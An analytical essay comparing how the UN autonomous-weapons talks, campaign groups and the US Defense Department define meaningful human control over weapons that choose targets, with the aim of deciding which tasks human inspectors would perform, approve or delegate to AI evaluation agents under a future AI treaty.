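# Human control of autonomous weapons as a model for automated inspection under an AI treaty

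## What is being compared?

Autonomous weapons are weapons that can pick out and attack a target without a person choosing it. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss which decisions about such weapons must stay with people. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

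Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and somebody would have to check that states and companies comply. AI systems would probably do much of the checking, because they can run and grade tests far faster than people can. Which parts of that work would a human inspector still have to do, or at least authorise? States have spent more than a decade on a similar question about autonomous weapons, so their work is a natural place to look for an answer.

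### The weapons talks

The CCW itself contains mostly general provisions and procedure. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols attached to it. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists five so far in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers, and on explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another. In 1995 states adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers before anyone had used such weapons. They can no longer act that early on autonomous weapons, because some are already in service.

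The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block what most of the others want. This happened in November 2026, when the US, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Most of the detailed work goes on in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Every party to the convention may attend, and so may other states, international organisations and campaign groups, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains. States held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up the group, which first met in 2017. It cannot make law, but in 2023 states gave it a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant that delegates had to write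 down what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's remarks in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

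All this work concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. To engage a target is to attack it. Diplomats call the three tasks the critical functions. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, which matters because nearly every real system works that way.

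Delegates also started from existing law, because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. The draft repeatedly names three of its rules. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, so they may target a mobile rocket launcher but not an ice-cream van. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, so an army may not bring down an occupied block of flats to destroy one parked lorry. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. If commuters cross a bridge by day and only supply convoys cross it by night, the attacker should strike at night.

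### One attack, step by step

Armed forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into standard steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The table applies these steps to an attack on a mobile air-defence radar, once with people doing the work and once with the Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries an explosive charge and circles over an area until it detects a radar. The details of the Harpy come from *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter.

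| Step | People do the work | The Harpy does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts notice a suspicious radar signal | The drone circles over its assigned area and searches for radar emissions |
| Fix | Staff work out where the signal comes from | The drone homes in on the source |
| Track | Staff follow the radar as it moves | The drone follows the signal and breaks off if the radar stops emitting |
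| Target | A commander decides that the object is a lawful target and chooses a weapon | The drone compares the signal with a stored library of enemy radars |
| Engage | A pilot fires a missile | The drone dives on a confirmed match |
| Exploit and assess | Staff make use of the result and check the damage | Nothing: the drone has exploded, and people take over again |

A machine can replace a person in every row but the last, and software could do part of the damage assessment too. Replacing people in the early rows does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, because plenty of software finds and tracks objects and then shows them to a commander, who decides. The Lieber Institute article distinguishes autonomous weapons, which choose the specific target after launch, from tools that inform a human's choice.

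People have not disappeared from the right-hand column, however. Before the launch, designers and operators decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, built the library of signals and fixed how close a match has to be. What they did not do is look at the particular radar that the drone hit. Sari makes this precise by taking apart one of the precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari divides that duty into four tasks:

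- gather information about the target
- judge how reliable the information is
- classify the target in law
- confirm that the thing about to be hit is the thing so classified

With the Harpy, people complete the legal classification in advance for a whole category of objects, and the drone does the rest for one object at a time. Lawyers disagree about whether that division satisfies the law, but it seems to describe correctly who does what. It also shows why "is there a human in the loop?" is too coarse a question, since a human is nearly always involved somewhere, and systems differ in which step the human takes and how long before the shot.

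### An inspectorate for AI

Now suppose states have agreed that no developer may release an AI model that gives an untrained person more than a set amount of help in making a biological weapon. A developer declares that its new model is under the limit. An international inspectorate sends evaluation agents, which are AI systems that can design, run and grade tests with little human help. The agents give the model several thousand tasks, score its answers and draft a report. A human inspector reads the draft and signs it.

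Neither the inspectorate nor the AI treaty it would enforce exists, so any claim about its inspectors is an extrapolation from written proposals and from institutions with other purposes.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports outside checks on AI models. At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called on states to begin discussions on a global framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and with independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, and he repeated his demand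 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The reported call did not specify who would do the evaluating.

Researchers have gone into much more detail, though mostly about computer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives perhaps the fullest account. For rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, it describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that depend on people could start fairly soon, but those that depend on hardware will probably be vulnerable to cheating until engineers solve a long list of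 open problems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about the interim, because inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors. In that comparison, the inspectors verify what the chips are doing. Testing what a model can do is a separate task. Baker and colleagues treat it as one of four subgoals, which is to verify evaluation results or, more generally, that a declared model has the properties it must have. The other three are to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, to account for the use of known data centres, and to rule out hidden ones. The scenario of the signed report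 concerns only the testing. There are also proposals for a permanent institution. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the UN would convene and which would exist in an initial form by 2028.

Such a body would use AI agents partly because it lacks instruments like the ones trained nuclear inspectors rely on. Under a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm in advance.

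*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, arguing that an inspector must be as capable as the thing inspected to verify its capability, though not for physical verification. This is too strong as a general rule, since a weak chess player can establish that a program beats grandmasters by watching it win. It is much more plausible for the tests that matter here, where someone has to judge whether a model's forty-page laboratory plan would work, and do so for thousands of answers. Human testers alone would have trouble keeping up, and agents are the obvious remedy.

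### Perform, approve, delegate

An inspector can relate to a piece of work in three ways, and it helps to have fixed words for them.

To *perform* a task is to do it oneself. For example, the inspector personally questions the engineers who trained the model instead of having an agent conduct the interview.

To *approve* a task is to authorise an agent's work before it takes effect. An agent proposes the test's 500 tasks, and none of them runs until the inspector agrees to the list.

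To *delegate* a task is to let the agent do it and check only samples or logs. For example, an agent grades 10,000 answers, and the inspector rereads 200 chosen at random.

The inspector who signs the final report and the officer who launches a Harpy both authorise something general and leave the particulars to a machine. The officer approves a launch over a certain area, and the Harpy selects the radar to attack. The inspector approves the report but has delegated the grading, and may have delegated the choice of questions as well, so one signature can cover a great many steps that no person looked at.

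### Findings and determinations

The signed report also needs a limit on what it can establish. Suppose it records that the model scored 62 on a test for which the agreement allows at most 50. That is a *technical finding*, a description of test results, and another team could repeat the tests and get a different number. Concluding that the state has broken the agreement is a *compliance determination*, a legal or political judgment that does not follow from the score alone. The developer may have given the inspectors a different version from the one it released, or the agreement may exempt research models.

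A good score doesn't prove compliance either, because an agent can test only the models it has access to. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing facilities becomes intractable as the amount of hardware needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

Nuclear inspection already separates the two kinds of statement. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its inspection reports to a Board of Governors made up of states, and the board can refer non-compliance to the UN Security Council. This separation can delay consequences. In Iran's case, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes, inspection could identify non-compliance, but the consequences took decades to arrive.

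Neither inspectors nor a board of states can also judge from scores whether the limit was sensible, and that question belongs to whoever writes the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that one can verify beyond doubt that a model scores below some threshold and still not know whether staying below it makes anyone safer.

Both autonomous weapons and automated inspections require a decision about which steps a person must take. The steps discussed in the Geneva talks lead to the use of force, where a mistake can kill someone before anybody notices it. An inspectorate's steps lead to evidence, and a mistake there puts a false statement in front of governments that may act on it. The question is whether rules that diplomats worked out for the use of force can help an inspectorate decide how to handle evidence.

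## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe the control people should keep over weapons that can choose their own targets. States have never agreed on a definition, and even supporters of the idea disagree about its content, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Most proposals require that a person decide to use the weapon, know enough to decide sensibly, and answer for the result. They differ on whether that person must judge each target and whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

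### In, on and out of the loop

Before the phrase caught on, people mostly talked about "the loop", meaning a cycle of decisions that a machine goes through with or without a person. The term comes from engineering. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA already separated control systems with a human in the loop from those without one, as DiNapoli recounts in *The End of the Loop* (2026). In November 2012 the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report against "killer robots" that sorted weapons into three groups:

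- *In the loop:* the robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command.
- *On the loop:* the robot selects and attacks by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it.
- *Out of the loop:* the robot selects and attacks without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch also argued that an "on the loop" weapon is really out of the loop if its operator has very limited ability to supervise it.

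How the scheme classifies a system depends on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car down when it gets too close to the one in front. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including steering and the decision to switch on the cruise control. If it covers only keeping a distance, the driver of the same car is on the loop, because they just monitor that task.

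The label "human-in-the-loop" is also ambiguous for the Harpy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) treats the launch as the last human decision. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, and that no current system had the loitering mode. Its promotional material contradicted this by advertising many hours of autonomous loitering. But even someone who believed the promotional material could call the Harpy a human-in-the-loop weapon by counting the launch as part of the loop.

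Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, suggest asking which task the machine does. Once set, a landmine and a toaster both work with the human out of the loop, and both use very simple switches, but the mine is frightening because of its task. Similarly, an autonomous car may do all the driving while the passenger still chooses the destination.

DiNapoli's other main complaint is that the scheme sets no minimum for what the human contributes. A person paying no attention counts as in the loop just as much as one who has studied the target.

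### Information, action, accountability

Article 36, a British campaign group, tried to supply that minimum. It was the first to write of "meaningful human control", in a 2013 paper on UK policy, according to Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. The paper set three requirements:

- *Information:* the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason why someone or something has suggested a specific object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the effects the weapon will have.
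- *Action:* a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability:* the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Whether a human fires the weapon would be a poor test of meaningful control. Someone could sit in a room and press a button that fires a weapon whenever a bulb lights up, without any idea of what the weapon is aimed at or why. Article 36 used a similar example to explain what "meaningful" excludes.

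The phrase became a major theme at the CCW's first meeting of experts in May 2014. Article 36 told delegates that the adjective mattered less than the concept, and that others used "significant", "appropriate", "proper" or "necessary" for the same or similar ideas. In hindsight, this seems to have underestimated the importance of the adjective, because the US government was already using "appropriate" with much looser conditions.

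At the same meeting the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that favours restrictions, proposed a much stricter test. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and the ability to react to any changes since the attack was planned. People would have to think actively about the target and the likely accidental effects, and have enough time to do so. There would also have to be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

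Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked perfect real-time awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. This seems right about past practice, and it means that ICRAC's test would rule out many weapons that hardly anyone objects to. It is less convincing as an argument about what to require of new weapons, because a new weapon, unlike a rock, might spend six hours searching for a target.

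### One judgment per attack

Article 36's fuller account came in a briefing paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36. They list four elements:

- *Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.* The weapon behaves as expected within known conditions, fails gracefully when it breaks, and lets a user find out why it did what it did.
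- *Accurate information for the user,* covering the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- *Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention.* A person starts the weapon while the information about the context is still relevant. Some person, process or other system can step in later.
- *Accountability to a certain standard.* Identifiable people know that they will face consequences, and so do the organisations that produce the system.

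All of these come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes concede that how much is enough will be a political choice. They are firmer that the control must be at the tactical level (particular fights), rather than the operational level (campaigns) or the strategic level (the aims of a war). Their reason is that the duty to take precautions in Additional Protocol I falls on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". A general who approves a campaign does not, by doing so, control every attack in it. A weapon also may not go on from one attack to the next without a new order and a new legal judgment by a human.

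Much therefore depends on what counts as one "attack". An attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and the law sets no clear limit on how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last. An army could call a day-long hunt across a province a single attack, and would then need only one human judgment for it. This danger is why Roff and Moyes reject the simple answer that autonomous weapons must comply with the law. If the meaning of "attack" can expand to fit the technology, compliance may not require much. They want the requirement of human control to prevent that expansion, but they don't say how long an attack may last or how large an area it may cover.

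An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty. A rule might require inspectors to approve "each test", but a test could be a single question put to a model, a set of 500 questions, or a month of work by evaluation agents. The rule means little until someone defines how much one test can include.

### A definition built on existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre's primer, published a year earlier by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins with what armed forces already do. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft without anyone pressing a button for each one. People control such a system by setting its rules of engagement, switching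 it on, and watching it so that they can switch it off.

A definition that excluded such weapons would have little chance of adoption, the primer argues, and would also miss whatever is new about autonomy. It proposes three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
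- Designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators have the training to exercise it.

None of these requires the ability to abort an attack. A "fire and forget" missile can't be recalled after launch, but it can still be under meaningful human control because a trained operator understands how it will behave and where it works badly. One person doesn't have to know everything, either. A pilot may bomb a target that other people chose, in which case each of them is responsible for their own part.

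The information component is tied to lawfulness, so any dispute about what the law requires also affects it. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought. One regards meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law. The other regards it as an additional rule, which would forbid a weapon without such control even if the weapon broke no other rule. The primer doesn't choose between them, and CNAS (2015) told the CCW in April 2015 that its account of control in existing weapons left open whether states should adopt the concept.

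### Limits, supervision and reasons

The next two accounts are less concerned with the moment of decision. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues looked for practical measures on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found three kinds:

- *Limits on the weapon,* such as the types of target it may attack, the area it may cover and the time for which it may operate.
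- *Limits on the environment,* for example using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings.
- *Human supervision,* so that someone can follow what the weapon does and intervene.

An advantage of this approach is that an army can write such limits into its orders. It also suggests that one kind of measure can make up for a shortage of another. For example, ten unsupervised minutes are less worrying over open sea than over a town. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* recommends a related test based on time, geography and discernment.

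The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a more abstract approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), setting two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy radars but would hold fire if there were patients next door. A weapon tracks those reasons only if it changes its behavior when patients arrive. A system meets the tracing condition if its conduct can be traced to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects, so a signature from someone who doesn't understand the weapon isn't enough.

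A machine that responded perfectly to every relevant reason would satisfy the tracking condition without any human decision during the attack, a consequence many campaigners would dislike. Roff and Moyes would object, because their account requires a person to apply the law to each attack, however well a machine might do it. So part of the disagreement is about whether control is a property of the results or something a person does.

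### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different phrase. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, also from November 2012, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

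The United States chose the words "appropriate" and "judgment" for their flexibility. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and that what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. "Judgment" refers to human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, and a commander can finish making these decisions before launch.

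Most of the directive's firm requirements concern what happens before anyone uses the weapon:

- Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- It must finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its interface.
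- If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it has to go through testing again.
- Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

People who use the weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The 2023 revision kept this requirement, as Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

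A weapon could fail these constraints, but the directive sets no minimum for the judgment itself. It neither requires a person to consider each target nor limits how old the commander's information may be. The time limit must match what the commander intends, whether that is ten minutes or ten hours. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed form. That is plausible under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, because testing, training and clear interfaces make up most of its third component, but hard to accept under Roff and Moyes's definition, which requires a judgment for every attack.

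American allies mix the two vocabularies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British rule that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and a wider policy, also British, of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". It also quotes a NATO principle that combines appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility.

The requirements listed above come from the 2023 version of the American directive, which may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon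 met the deadline.

The hints about what an update might contain are mixed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that it would reassess earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But the June memorandum calls for all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to AI weapons in flight, a munition that nobody can contact after launch would have trouble meeting it.

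### Control before the last click

In all these definitions, a commander or operator faces a weapon and decides. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that this picture leaves out most of the control that armed forces exercise. Ekelhof attended targeting courses and wargames and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners. Their work follows a six-phase NATO cycle, and people make decisions in every phase.

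The choice of targets starts before the cycle does. NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets and passes them down with its objectives and restrictions. The operation's commander then turns these into military tasks. In the next phase, staff analyse, vet, validate and prioritise possible targets. Other staff then work out which weapon or non-lethal method suits each target. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence personnel, who don't fire weapons, do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

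By the time a pilot releases a bomb on a planned target, there may be little left to decide. Saxon describes fighter pilots who check that their weapons contain the right coordinates and seem to be working, and then drop them. The chain of command and the officer who approved the mission are responsible for making sure that the target is correct. The process as a whole therefore involves much more human control than the pilot's part in it would suggest.

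Ekelhof concludes that the debate should move from autonomous weapons to autonomous *targeting*. Software that sorts intelligence or proposes targets can change how much control people have without being part of any weapon. It might strengthen control by helping staff understand the situation better, or weaken it if they adopt the software without thinking through how it changes their decisions. In a related proposal, CSIS would treat the "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

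This is a persuasive description of planned NATO operations, though other armed forces may work differently, and targets that appear suddenly leave less time for so many steps. It shows that control is spread over hundreds of people, but it doesn't provide a standard for how much of that control a machine may take over. Roff and Moyes would add that human decisions higher up can't replace a judgment about the particular attack. And if each person decides only a small part, it may be hard to find anyone answerable for the whole.

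### Six hours over one area

The definitions are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose that at six in the morning a commander launches a munition like the Harpy over an area thirty kilometres across. Staff have checked the area and found no civilians near the places where the enemy usually puts its radars. The munition will circle for up to six hours and dive on the first signal that matches one in its library of radar signals. Nobody can recall it after launch. At eleven, the enemy parks a mobile radar next to a clinic and switches it on, and the munition attacks.

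Did a human have meaningful control over that attack?

| Standard | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch's loop | No, out of the loop | Nobody commanded this strike or could override it |
| Article 36, 2013 | Doubtful | The commander acted and is accountable, but knew nothing about this particular radar |
| ICRAC, 2014 | No | The commander could neither see the clinic nor abort |
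| Roff and Moyes | Probably not | The morning's information was out of date, and nobody could step in |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Possibly | It depends on whether the morning's information could justify six hours of hunting |
| ICRC and SIPRI | Only in part | The target type, area and time had limits, but civilians were present and nobody was supervising |
| Tracking | No | The munition responded to the radar signal and could not respond to the clinic |
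| Tracing | Yes, with a condition | The commander must have understood the weapon and accepted responsibility |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably | The weapon had passed its reviews and stayed within the intended time and area |

The answers for the ICRC and SIPRI measures and for the directive are the most open to argument, because both let the required amount of control depend on context. A US commander might well decide that six hours was too long for an area with clinics, and the directive would support that decision but not require it.

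Adding a camera and a radio link to the munition, so that an operator can call it off, would change some of the answers. The munition would move from out of the loop to on the loop, and it would meet ICRAC's demand for a way to abort. The weapon and its operator together could also track the commander's reasons, if the operator noticed the clinic in time. Horowitz and Scharre's answer need not change much, since they never required a link.

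If the link is removed again and the six hours are cut to ten minutes, the commander's information is probably still good when the munition strikes. That removes one of Roff and Moyes's objections and makes the ICRC and SIPRI limits much more reassuring. ICRAC's answer is still no. Human Rights Watch would still classify the weapon as out of the loop, even though most people would find it far less troubling than the six-hour version.

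The number of munitions matters too. The Harpy's promotional material describes several drones hunting together over a wide area. If the commander launches ten with one order, we can't apply Roff and Moyes's account without knowing whether this is one attack or ten, a question they left open.

Ekelhof's approach would start with decisions made much earlier in the day, or the week before, when people put enemy radars on the list of approved targets, drew the boundary of the area and settled on six hours. If intelligence staff knew that the enemy liked to park its radars beside clinics, the serious mistake came when they failed to pass this on, or when a planner ignored it. The officer who pressed the launch button at six may have had no way of finding out.

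## Which decisions did the UN talks reserve for people?

The texts that states worked out in Geneva let machines identify, select and attack targets under certain conditions. People have to assess whether the law permits the use of a weapon, set limits on it, authorise significant changes to its mission, and answer for the outcome. States did not agree that a person must choose or confirm each target. The texts create no new legal obligations, and delegations interpreted the same words differently until the last evening of the talks.

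### Responsibility without a list of decisions

In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One was that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The stated reason was that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

This principle establishes who is responsible for an attack, but not who, or what, makes each decision in it. A commander can be responsible for a Harpy's strike on a radar that no person chose. Another principle allowed people and machines to interact in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as the result complied with the law. A government could accept both principles and still hand almost any task to a machine.

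### Five measures in the December 2025 draft

The rolling text was more specific. In the December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS, the general requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which has to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. States "should" provide it through measures that include these five:

- *Command and legal assessment.* The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command. A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular those raised by the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
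- *Anticipation and limits.* Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To that end they restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- *Mission changes.* The weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
- *Deactivation.* Someone can switch the weapon off in good time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
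- *Place and object.* The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The draft can be summarized as letting machines perform the three critical functions (identifying, selecting and engaging a target), while people keep the legal assessment, the setting of limits, changes to the mission and the power to stop. The text supports the part about machines well. No paragraph forbids a machine to perform any of the three functions. Under the draft, states are to limit the number of engagements that a weapon "can undertake autonomously", which would make no sense if every engagement needed a person. The draft bans other things outright, such as weapons that are incapable of lawful use, and uses whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

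The part about people needs correcting, especially on the power to stop. Because the measure says "and/or", a timer would be enough, so a munition that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself after six hours. The drafters wanted the weapon to stop but did not require that a person be able to stop it. This is much weaker than ICRAC's 2014 demand for a way to abort an attack.

The rule on mission changes depends heavily on the word "significantly". A munition that finds no radars and starts to attack lorries has clearly changed its mission significantly, while one that searches the eastern half of its area before the western half presumably has not. The draft sets no threshold for cases in between, such as a weapon that extends its own search by twenty minutes.

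People set the limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, but they may make those limits almost as wide as they like. The measures contain no maximum area or time, as the ICRC pointed out during the final session, according to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An army could let its weapon operate across a whole province for a month. It would then struggle to anticipate the weapon's effects, and the duty to anticipate them probably constrains commanders more than the limits do. The draft also words this duty as a prohibition, while it says only that states "should" adopt the limits.

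Anticipating a weapon's effects is therefore a human task, as is answering for them. The draft repeats the 2019 principle that accountability cannot pass to machines, and it calls for training, understandable interfaces and internal procedures to investigate possible violations. Much of the human work comes long before an attack. States should review the legality of new weapons and major modifications, test weapons in realistic simulations, and counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

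The earlier munition, which circled for up to six hours and hit a radar beside a clinic, does surprisingly well on these measures. It had a commander, and its target type, area and time were all limited. It could attack only once, and it never changed its mission. If it also destroys itself after six hours, it meets the measure on deactivation. But it is doubtful whether anyone at six in the morning could adequately anticipate a strike at eleven, because the enemy could move its radars in between.

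### What changed by September 2026

The chair revised the text several more times before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The most exact public account of the adopted definition is Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and statements by the chair and delegates in the meeting room describe other changes. The last column of the table shows whether each entry describes the adopted report or only a draft.

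| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 | Basis for the September entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical functions | The weapon "can" identify, select and engage a target | The weapon "is capable of" all three, in a way that kills | Adopted text, quoted by EJIL: Talk! |
| How the parts fit together | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" | Adopted text, quoted by EJIL: Talk! |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | The chair's summary after adoption |
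| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, or all international law that applies in armed conflict | Human Rights Watch for the narrower version, the chair's summary for the wider one |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Gone | Human Rights Watch on the adopted text |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Gone | Human Rights Watch on the adopted text |
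| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Gone | Draft of 3 September |
| Number of attacks | One of the limits | Missing | A draft from the final week |
| Mission changes | No significant change without a person | Kept, apparently with "material" as the threshold | Draft of 3 September and a statement on 4 September |

The statements made around the adoption do not show whether the adopted text again mentions the number of attacks. Several delegations had asked for it, and the ICRC called it useful and concrete guidance on the scale of an operation. Omitting it would matter because limits on area and time alone would allow a swarm to make fifty attacks where the commander expected two.

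References to "paragraph 36" can also mislead, because the numbering changed. In the draft delegates debated early in the final week, paragraph 36 contained the general requirement of control and human judgment. By the last evening it had apparently become the list of measures, since its subparagraph D dealt with mission parameters.

The chair removed the paragraph containing the rule against making or acquiring unlawful weapons. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He suggested that states could return to the paragraph in negotiations on an instrument.

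Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". They were not in the December draft but appeared in the June 2026 version as a requirement on the critical functions. The draft of 3 September still referred to predictability, reliability and traceability, though Chile complained in that day's United Nations debate that explainability no longer had the same standing. The report adopted a day later contains none of the four words. Sari had argued in the Lieber Institute article that they set a threshold for handing a task to a machine, by requiring that the operator be able to anticipate how the machine will perform the task and account afterwards for how it did.

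The talks kept a weaker requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week. An earlier draft had required states to ensure an understanding, but the chair changed this to ensuring that the effects *can* be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee. A clear manual that the operator never opened might satisfy the new wording, but it would not meet the separate expectation of training, if that was kept from December.

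### Where the word "human" stands

The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" means that "human" strictly describes only the judgement, rather than both nouns as before.

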